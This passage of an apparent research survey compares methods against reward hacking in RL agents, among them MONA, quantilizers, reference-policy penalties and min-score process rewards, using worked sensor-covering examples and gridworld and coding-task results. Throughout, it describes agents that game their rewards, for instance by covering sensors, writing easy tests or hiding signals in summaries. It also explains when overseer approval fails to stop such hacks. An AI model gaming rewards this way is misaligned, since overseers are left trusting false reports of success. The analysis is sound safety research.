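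Conservative methods can reduce these single-step hacks. Yu and colleagues' caution method, for example, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. Conservative methods can also discourage a multi-step hack if it involves unusual behaviour or uncertain rewards. They are weakest when a hack is familiar and the reward model confidently overrates it. MONA still removes the incentive to prepare for such a hack, as long as the overseer's approval does not depend on the false reward.

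MONA stops an action from earning credit from later rewards, so it can prevent a multi-step hack even when the later step needs no special skill. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by giving the trained agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary RL training, the copy's decisions earned nearly as much reward as the agent's own, so the hack relied on how the model already interpreted such text. Later the agent became better at decoding its own summaries, and the hack depended on both steps. MONA prevented both forms because it never rewarded a summary for the decision that followed.

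### When the good policy is far from the reference policy

A penalty for leaving the reference policy must deter the hack without ruling out improvement. Suppose the agent in the sensor example maximises its observed reward minus λ√χ². With the workers' original habits as the reference policy, √χ² is about 1 for always preparing and 32 for always covering the sensor. Always preparing beats the reference policy if λ is below 0.25 and beats always covering if λ is above 0.01, so a wide range of values works.

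If the workers prepare only 0.2 per cent of the time, √χ² for always preparing rises to about 22. Always preparing then beats the reference policy only if λ is below 0.022, and beats always covering only if λ is above 0.032, so no value of λ lets it beat both.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four gridworlds. In one of them, the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10. For each gridworld they trained three policies. They trained the reference policy in a version without the hack and then froze it. The second policy learned from the observed reward and hacked it, and the third learned from the true reward. They then checked whether any positive λ would rank the third policy above the other two. The table gives the percentage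 of ten training runs in which one did:

| Policies and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly greedy, √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax policies choose better-looking actions more often, while mostly greedy ones take the best-looking action except for an occasional random move. The results depend heavily on which type is used, so the individual percentages are hard to rely on. The test also ranks only three fixed policies. Opryshko and colleagues did not train a penalised agent, which might have settled on a fourth policy that improves on the reference without hacking. In a different tomato-watering gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalised agent did better than an agent trained on the true reward.

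Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. Before the agent learns from a surprising new experience, the method simulates further training with and without it. The agent scores the two policies using its current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if including it would lower the score. In all seven of their tasks, the method did about as well as training on the true reward.

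The evidence for the checking step is weaker than that result suggests. A simpler version that skipped the check and froze the reward model learned from early data matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In the tomato task, the full method worked only with a simulator that the agent's false perceptions did not affect. The method also needs early data free of hacking. Opryshko and colleagues accept that the method would not reject the boat's laps of the lagoon if the reward model had already learned to assign reward to the targets there.

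MONA can work from a badly behaved starting policy. In the camera gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues started an agent with a policy that always hacked the reward. MONA training removed the hacking and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch. A penalty for departing from that starting policy would have favoured keeping the hack. But the researchers still needed a well-behaved policy to supply the approval.

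### Choosing the settings

Farquhar and colleagues criticise KL penalties and quantilizers in an appendix, but do not test them experimentally. They argue that a KL penalty measures how far behaviour has moved, which is not directly related to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise it is. Overseers who cannot detect a hack also have trouble judging whether the penalty is strong enough. For quantilizers, both the fraction and the base distribution are hard to choose.

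MONA's optimisation horizon raises a similar problem. Developers can relax one-step training by counting the actual rewards of the next few steps and using approval for what comes after. Discounting, by contrast, never reduces a later reward's influence to zero. With γ = 0.9, a false reward of 1,000 that arrives 50 steps later still adds about 5 to the return. With a ten-step horizon, it adds nothing to what training maximises for the present action, though it may still have an indirect effect by shaping the agent's later actions within the horizon.

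In the camera gridworld, a longer horizon generally made both success and hacking more likely. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon let it do so without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task but hacked less than with very noisy approval.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. A developer who does not know what the hack is cannot use this result to choose a horizon, and they say a conservative estimate would be necessary. A longer horizon can also reduce the observed reward. In a small problem they construct, planning one step ahead earns 91 and planning two steps ahead earns −91.

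The step size may be easier to set than q, because developers can reason about how much damage a model could do in one step without having seen the hack. The right value of q depends on how often ordinary behaviour games the reward.

With a one-step horizon, its most cautious setting, MONA may also be more useful than the other designs at their most cautious, because it can still improve on what the overseer would have done, while their agents merely imitate or defer. This is the best argument for ranking MONA above conservative methods, but it depends on the quality of the overseer's approval, and the agents that Heath trained with a learned overseer rarely behaved as intended.

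### The designs side by side

The table separates methods that lower uncertain rewards, such as ensembles, from penalties for leaving a reference policy, because they fail in different ways.

| Design | What is doubted | Source of foresight | Hacks covered | What designers must trust | Typical failure | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | Predictions that vary across the uncertainty set | The agent's own planning | Single- and multi-step, if some model in the set predicts a bad result | The uncertainty set and any mentor | Doing too little or always deferring | β, or the size of the set |
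| Quantilizer | The very highest scores | The agent's scoring of plans | Single- and multi-step, if rare in the base distribution | The base distribution | Choosing the hack when q is too small | q |
| Reference-policy penalty | Rewards for unusual behaviour | Ordinary RL | Single- and multi-step, if rare under the reference policy | The reference policy | Hacking under a light penalty, imitation under a heavy one | λ, or the correlation r |
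| Lowering uncertain rewards | Rewards for unfamiliar or disputed behaviour | Ordinary RL, if the task has several steps | Single- and multi-step, if the measured uncertainty is high | The measure of uncertainty | Missing errors that all models or raters share | λ |
| Myopic training alone | All later rewards | None from the training objective | Multi-step only | The immediate reward | Ignoring delayed benefits | Horizon |
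| MONA | Later rewards as a reason for acting now | The overseer's approval | Multi-step only | The overseer and the step size | Missing good plans that the overseer does not understand | Horizon, step size and source of approval |

### What a fair experiment would hold equal

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to compare MONA directly with a conservative method or a quantilizer. Farquhar et al. and Heath compare MONA with ordinary RL, and Opryshko et al. do not include it.

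A fair experiment would give every method the same starting model, environment, observed reward and help. Equal help is harder to arrange for conservative methods than for ordinary RL, because conservative methods use help in other forms. In the camera gridworld, for instance, the well-behaved policy behind MONA's approval should also be available to a quantilizer as its base distribution and to a penalised agent as its reference policy. Otherwise MONA might score higher only because it had better information.

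A comparison should also count people's time. Lindner said that MONA saves some computation during training, but that collecting approval probably takes more resources than this saves. He also said that in some experiments MONA found good first steps more easily and so learned from less data. An experiment could give each method the same number of hours of human judgement, which people would use to approve actions for MONA or provide demonstrations for a quantilizer.

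The researchers would have to choose q, λ and the horizon without looking at the true reward, since developers who distrust their reward do not have the true one. They could also report results across the whole range of settings. If MONA had a higher true reward than quantilizers at every rate of hacking, it would be the clear winner, though Lindner saw no clear winner in theory. If each did better at some rates, the better choice would depend on how much hacking a developer could tolerate.

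The results should include how often the agent completes the task as intended, hacks the reward, or fails without hacking. A hacking rate of zero means little by itself, as Heath's barely trained agents showed. The coding task would be a good place to start because it allows both a multi-step hack (writing easy tests) and a single-step one (copying the expected answers). The researchers would have to leave out the length penalty that discouraged copying, or apply it to every method.

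## Can conservatism be combined with foresight from approval?

An agent that doubts every later reward stops planning ahead, and MONA restores foresight only as far as the overseer can foresee. Late in their interview, Filan asked Lindner which other designs interested him, and Lindner suggested that an agent might be uncertain how much of an untrusted reward it will get, be conservative about that amount, and also receive something like MONA's approval to recover the foresight it loses by being cautious. He described the broad idea as "using more conservative optimization but then using foresight from a different source". He did not claim that approval was the only suitable source, and the mentors in Cohen and Hutter's design are another. He offered the idea as something worth studying and gave no formula, algorithm or results.

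### A floor on trust

There are many ways to turn the suggestion into a training objective. A simple one, which is not Lindner's, scores each action by

immediate reward + approval + w × later reward

where w is the share of the later observed reward that the agent counts as real. Suppose the designer knows only that w lies between some floor and 1. A worst-case agent then scores each plan at the value of w that is least favourable to it and picks the plan with the highest score.

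If later rewards are never negative, a smaller w can only lower a plan's score. The worst case is therefore always w at its floor, and the agent behaves exactly as if w equalled that floor. With a floor of 0, the later reward disappears and the formula becomes MONA's. With a floor of 1, the agent does ordinary RL with approval added to its rewards.

The coding and loan experiments by Farquhar and colleagues already cover both ends of this range. Ordinary RL (w = 1) led to reward hacking, and MONA (w = 0) did not.

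The safe values in between might be very small. In the coding task, where writing tests counted a tenth as much as passing them, suppose that easy tests lower the test-writing score by 0.2 but let the program pass an extra 40 per cent of the tests. Writing easy tests then loses 0.02 of reward and gains 0.4w, so it increases the total reward when w exceeds 0.05.

### Thresholds in the two-step example

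In the sensor example, suppose the overseer gives an approval of 0.6 to preparing properly, 0.1 to covering the sensor and 0 to the small gain. The totals are

- preparing: 0.6 + 0.7w
- covering the sensor: 0.1 + 1.0w
- taking the small gain: 0.2

Preparing beats covering by 0.5 when w is 0 and by 0.2 when w is 1, so the agent prepares properly at every w from 0 to 1. Without approval, it did not do so at any w.

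Weaker approval gives less protection. If the overseer gives 0.3 to preparing and 0.2 to covering, the totals become 0.3 + 0.7w and 0.2 + 1.0w, and covering the sensor wins once w exceeds 1/3. A worst-case agent with a floor of 0.1 on w would still prepare, but an agent that considered every w between 0.1 and 1 equally likely would use the average, 0.55, and cover the sensor.

MONA prepares properly with either set of approvals, so here the later reward adds risk and no benefit. Counting the later reward helps when the overseer ranks the actions correctly but underestimates how much the good one is worth. Suppose preparing gets an approval of 0.15 and the other two actions get 0. MONA takes the small gain, because 0.2 is more than 0.15. The combined agent chooses preparing over the small gain once w exceeds about 0.07, and doesn't switch to covering until w reaches 0.5. Between those values,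 it earns a true reward of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for MONA and 0 for ordinary RL.

| Approval for preparing, covering, small gain | Takes the small gain | Prepares properly | Covers the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0 | Never | w from 0 to 1 | Never |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0 | Never | w below 1/3 | w above 1/3 |
| 0.15, 0, 0 | w below 0.07 | w from 0.07 to 0.5 | w above 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0 | w below 0.1 | Never | w above 0.1 |

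In the last row, the overseer sees no difference between preparing and covering, and then no value of w helps.

Preparing scores higher than covering as long as its lead in approval is larger than w times covering's lead in later reward. Covering's lead is only 0.3 here, but if the covered sensor read 1,000 instead of 1.0, even the strong approval would keep preparing ahead only while w stayed below about 0.0005. A designer therefore has to cap the later reward. The cap must apply to the total rather than to each step, because fifty later steps with a false reward of 1 each add up to 50.

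The formula also counts some benefits twice, because approval is already an estimate of an action's later effects. A designer could avoid this by giving approval a weight of 1 − w. With the strong approval, the totals would then be 0.6 + 0.1w for preparing and 0.1 + 0.9w for covering. Covering would score higher when w is above 0.625, so the double counting provides some of the protection against it.

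In tasks with more than two steps, the agent's preference can also reverse partway through. Suppose that w is 0.25 and that at the second step the agent can take a reward of 0.3 or wait for 1.0 at the third. At the first step, both rewards lie in the future and get the same weight, so waiting looks better. At the second step, only the later reward is multiplied by w, which reduces it to 0.25, so the agent takes the 0.3. Training therefore has to evaluate the first action by the rewards that the agent's actual later behaviour will bring, not those of the plan that looked best at the start. An overseer could also prevent this reversal by giving waiting a little extra approval.

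### Negative rewards change the worst case

The floor is the worst case for rewards, but the worst case for penalties is w = 1, because a penalty reduces the total most when the agent counts it in full.

Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from every later reading in the sensor example. The readings become −0.3 after preparing, 0 after covering the sensor and −1.0 after the small gain. Ordinary RL ranks the three plans as before. But with a floor of 0 and the weaker approval, the worst-case totals are now

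- preparing: 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- covering the sensor: 0.2 + 0 = 0.2
- taking the small gain: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

The agent now covers the sensor. With the original readings, the same floor made it a MONA agent that prepared properly. Covering the sensor created a false gain in that case, and the agent ignored it. With the new readings, covering the sensor hides a penalty, which the agent would otherwise count in full.

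Penalties are common in practice. The loan task gave a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, and the camera gridworld subtracted 0.01 for every step. A designer can add a constant to make every reward non-negative, which is harmless if all runs have the same length. But if the agent can affect the length, the constant changes its incentives. For example, adding 0.01 per step in the gridworld would cancel the penalty that encourages the agent to finish quickly.

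Applying the floor to penalties too would remove the agent's incentive to hide them. But the agent would then discount even accurate warnings of later harm, so the overseer would have to foresee that harm instead.

### Why an outside judgement helps

Approval adds information that the reward signal lacks. Everitt and colleagues analyse a general version of this in their model of corrupt rewards. Decoupled feedback in that model lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another, so observations from other states can contradict a false reading.

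They illustrate the difference with two states whose rewards are each either 0 or 1. At most one of the states is corrupt, and anything the agent learns in a corrupt state may be false. A question mark in the table marks a reward the agent cannot see from that state.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
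| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent cannot tell whether the reward observed in state 1 is falsely low, the reward observed in state 2 is falsely high, or both are accurate. With decoupled feedback, the agent observes the same pair of rewards from both states. That pair must be correct, because any other pair of true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, which the assumption rules out.

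The general theorem again assumes that at most k states are corrupt. An agent can then learn every true reward if each state is judged either from at least one state known to be safe or from more than 2k states. The proof uses a majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt and five report on the same reward, at least three reports are accurate and therefore agree. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then shrinks to zero, whereas with ordinary feedback the same kind of agent could have a regret of 0.99.

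Learning may be slow, because the agent in the proof explores by moving at random. For ten states, four actions and a longest journey of five steps, the bound on the expected learning time is about 21 billion steps. The theorem also assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes.

An overseer who judges the covering of a sensor before it happens is like a safe state, because the sensor has not yet distorted anything. Lindner made a similar point to Filan about the invented chemical that puts people in a good mood. He said that someone who watched a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more suspicious than someone who gave a reward after taking it. Filan replied that the same suspicion could make an overseer reject a strange business plan that would work.

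Approval still does not meet the theorem's requirements. The theorem assumes that reports from sound states are exact, but an overseer can only forecast. Everitt and colleagues add that their limit on corrupt states suits faulty sensors, and that people's mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. If every report were wrong in a consistent way, the agent could not tell this from a world where every report was right.

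They compare several sources of outside judgement. Stories can describe almost any state and reach the agent in many places. Careful human evaluation can take place in the laboratory, which designers can make safe. Watching a person act is less reliable because it mostly gives information about nearby states. In one example, an agent misreads a person's actions in one state as a wish to stay there, settles in that state and suffers the maximum regret. They expect agents that draw on several sources to be the safest, and note that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. This supports Lindner's broad idea more than any particular formula.

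### The nearest experiment

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of Lindner's suggestion between the interview in June 2025 and October 2026. In the closest experiment, which predates the interview, Farquhar and colleagues used the camera gridworld and varied both the quality of the approval and the number of steps of real reward that the agent optimised.

The approval was based on a well-behaved policy, which was the best one for a corrected reward that gave 1 for the first box in the hole and −1 for each further box. Normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 was added to that policy's value function. One of the higher noise levels had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the agent earned for a box.

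They then calculated the agent's behaviour by value iteration. Starting from a value of 0 for every state, the method repeats the update

value of a state = highest available (reward + approval + value of the next state)

After M updates, the agent considers M steps of reward when choosing. M = 1 is MONA, and M = 50 covers the whole run.

When the approval was noisy, a longer horizon could restore good performance without hacking. The same pattern appeared in larger grids, where both the task and the hack required longer horizons. This is the best evidence for Lindner's idea, since it shows that some trust in later rewards can make up for a poor overseer.

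However, at a noise level of 0.9 the agent hacked more than it did with no approval. Farquhar and colleagues consider this consistent with their view that myopia makes the agent safe and approval makes it competent. Another possible explanation is that noisy approval sometimes happens to reward the opening moves of the hack. The agent then has fewer steps left to plan, so it can complete the hack with a shorter horizon. If that is right, very poor approval is worse than none in a combined design.

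A horizon also limits trust differently from a floor. It counts rewards fully up to a certain step and not at all afterwards, while w reduces all later rewards by the same proportion. With w = 0.1, a false reward of 1,000 adds 100, however late it arrives. A horizon therefore protects better against hacks that take a long time to produce reward, while a floor preserves more of the honest rewards that arrive late, and a designer could use both.

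Farquhar and colleagues warn that the indirect influence of rewards beyond an intermediate horizon is hard to predict, but they think it is probably less harmful than optimising those rewards directly.

The descriptions of the method also differ in how often they add approval, which matters for anyone who wants to copy it. The formula in the main text adds approval once, after the last reward within the horizon, but the gridworld version adds it at every step. An agent with a ten-step horizon in the gridworld therefore collects ten approvals and the noise in each.

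Heath later ran the gridworld with learned approval and horizons of one and four steps, but those runs do not test the combination either, because the learned approval replaced the environment's reward instead of adding to it. A longer horizon therefore made the agent plan for later approval rather than later reward.

### Taking the lowest score

When training language models to reason, researchers have tried another kind of pessimism about later steps. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and ordinary RL adds up the scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites work that identified summing the scores as a primary cause of reward hacking. Defining a step's value as the minimum of the future rewards, rather than their sum, substantially reduced reward hacking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method of this kind,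 called PURE, for mathematical reasoning.

Neither survey connects this method with MONA, but the sensor example shows how it might work with approval. Let the first step's score be its immediate reward plus approval, and let the second step's score be the sensor's reading. With the strong approval, the lowest scores are

- preparing: the smaller of 0.6 and 0.7, which is 0.6
- covering the sensor: the smaller of 0.1 and 1.0, which is 0.1
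- taking the small gain: the smaller of 0.2 and 0, which is 0

The agent prepares properly, and the designer doesn't have to choose a floor. The agent also prepares properly with the weaker approval, and when preparing gets 0.15 and the other actions get nothing. A false reading of 1,000 would make no difference, because a high score at one step cannot compensate for a low score at another.

Under this rule, one mistaken low approval can make the agent reject a good plan. In many tasks most steps earn nothing, so nearly every plan has a minimum of 0 and the agent has no basis for choosing. The agent can also still have a reason to tamper. With the weaker approval, if the sensor would read only 0.15 for honest work, preparing scores 0.15 and covering the sensor scores 0.2.

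### Errors that approval and reward have in common

Outside information helps only if its errors differ from those of the reward. Three judges who each err 10 per cent of the time, independently, produce a wrong majority in 2.8 per cent of cases, whereas three copies of the same judge do so in 10 per cent. If a developer trains the approval model and the reward model on the same ratings, and the raters liked flattery, both models will favour flattering answers at every value of w.

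The false reward can also leak directly into the approval. Suppose the overseer consults a forecast of the later readings and raises each approval by a fifth of the forecast. The effective weight on the later reward is then w + 0.2. A designer who sets w to 0.2 with the weaker approval expects the agent to prepare properly, because 0.2 is below the threshold of 1/3. But the effective weight is 0.4, so the agent covers the sensor. Even setting w to 0 doesn't prevent this if the overseer adds more than a third of the forecast. A leak of this general kind brought hacking back in the loan experiment with outcome-based approval.

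### Where the floor could come from

Taken literally, the floor is the smallest share of a later observed reward that could be real. When a sensor has been covered, that share is 0. If such a hack is possible and the designer cannot tell which plans contain it, the only floor that holds for every plan is 0, and the combined design reduces to MONA. A designer who sets a positive floor is relying on approval to outweigh whatever false reward the agent finds.

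Measuring past behaviour does little to justify the bet. Auditors might find that 95 per cent of the observed reward in ordinary work was real, but an optimising agent would seek out the kinds of plans that produced the other 5 per cent. Raising w until hacking appears would work only if the designer could detect the hacking, and MONA is meant for cases where the designer cannot.

A designer could instead derive w from what the overseer can reliably distinguish. Suppose later rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1, and the first step of any hack scores at least 0.1 less than the best honest action in immediate reward plus approval. Later rewards can close that gap only if w is 0.1 or more, so any smaller w is safe. In the example with the weaker approval, this rule would limit w to less than 0.1, well under the actual threshold of 1/3.

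The designer does not need to know what the hack is, but the margin of 0.1 must hold even for hacks that nobody has thought of. When w is this small, the later reward can only affect the choice between actions that the overseer rates almost equally. This still helps when preparing gets an approval of 0.15 and the other actions get none. At w = 0.09, preparing scores about 0.21 and narrowly beats the small gain, which MONA would have taken.
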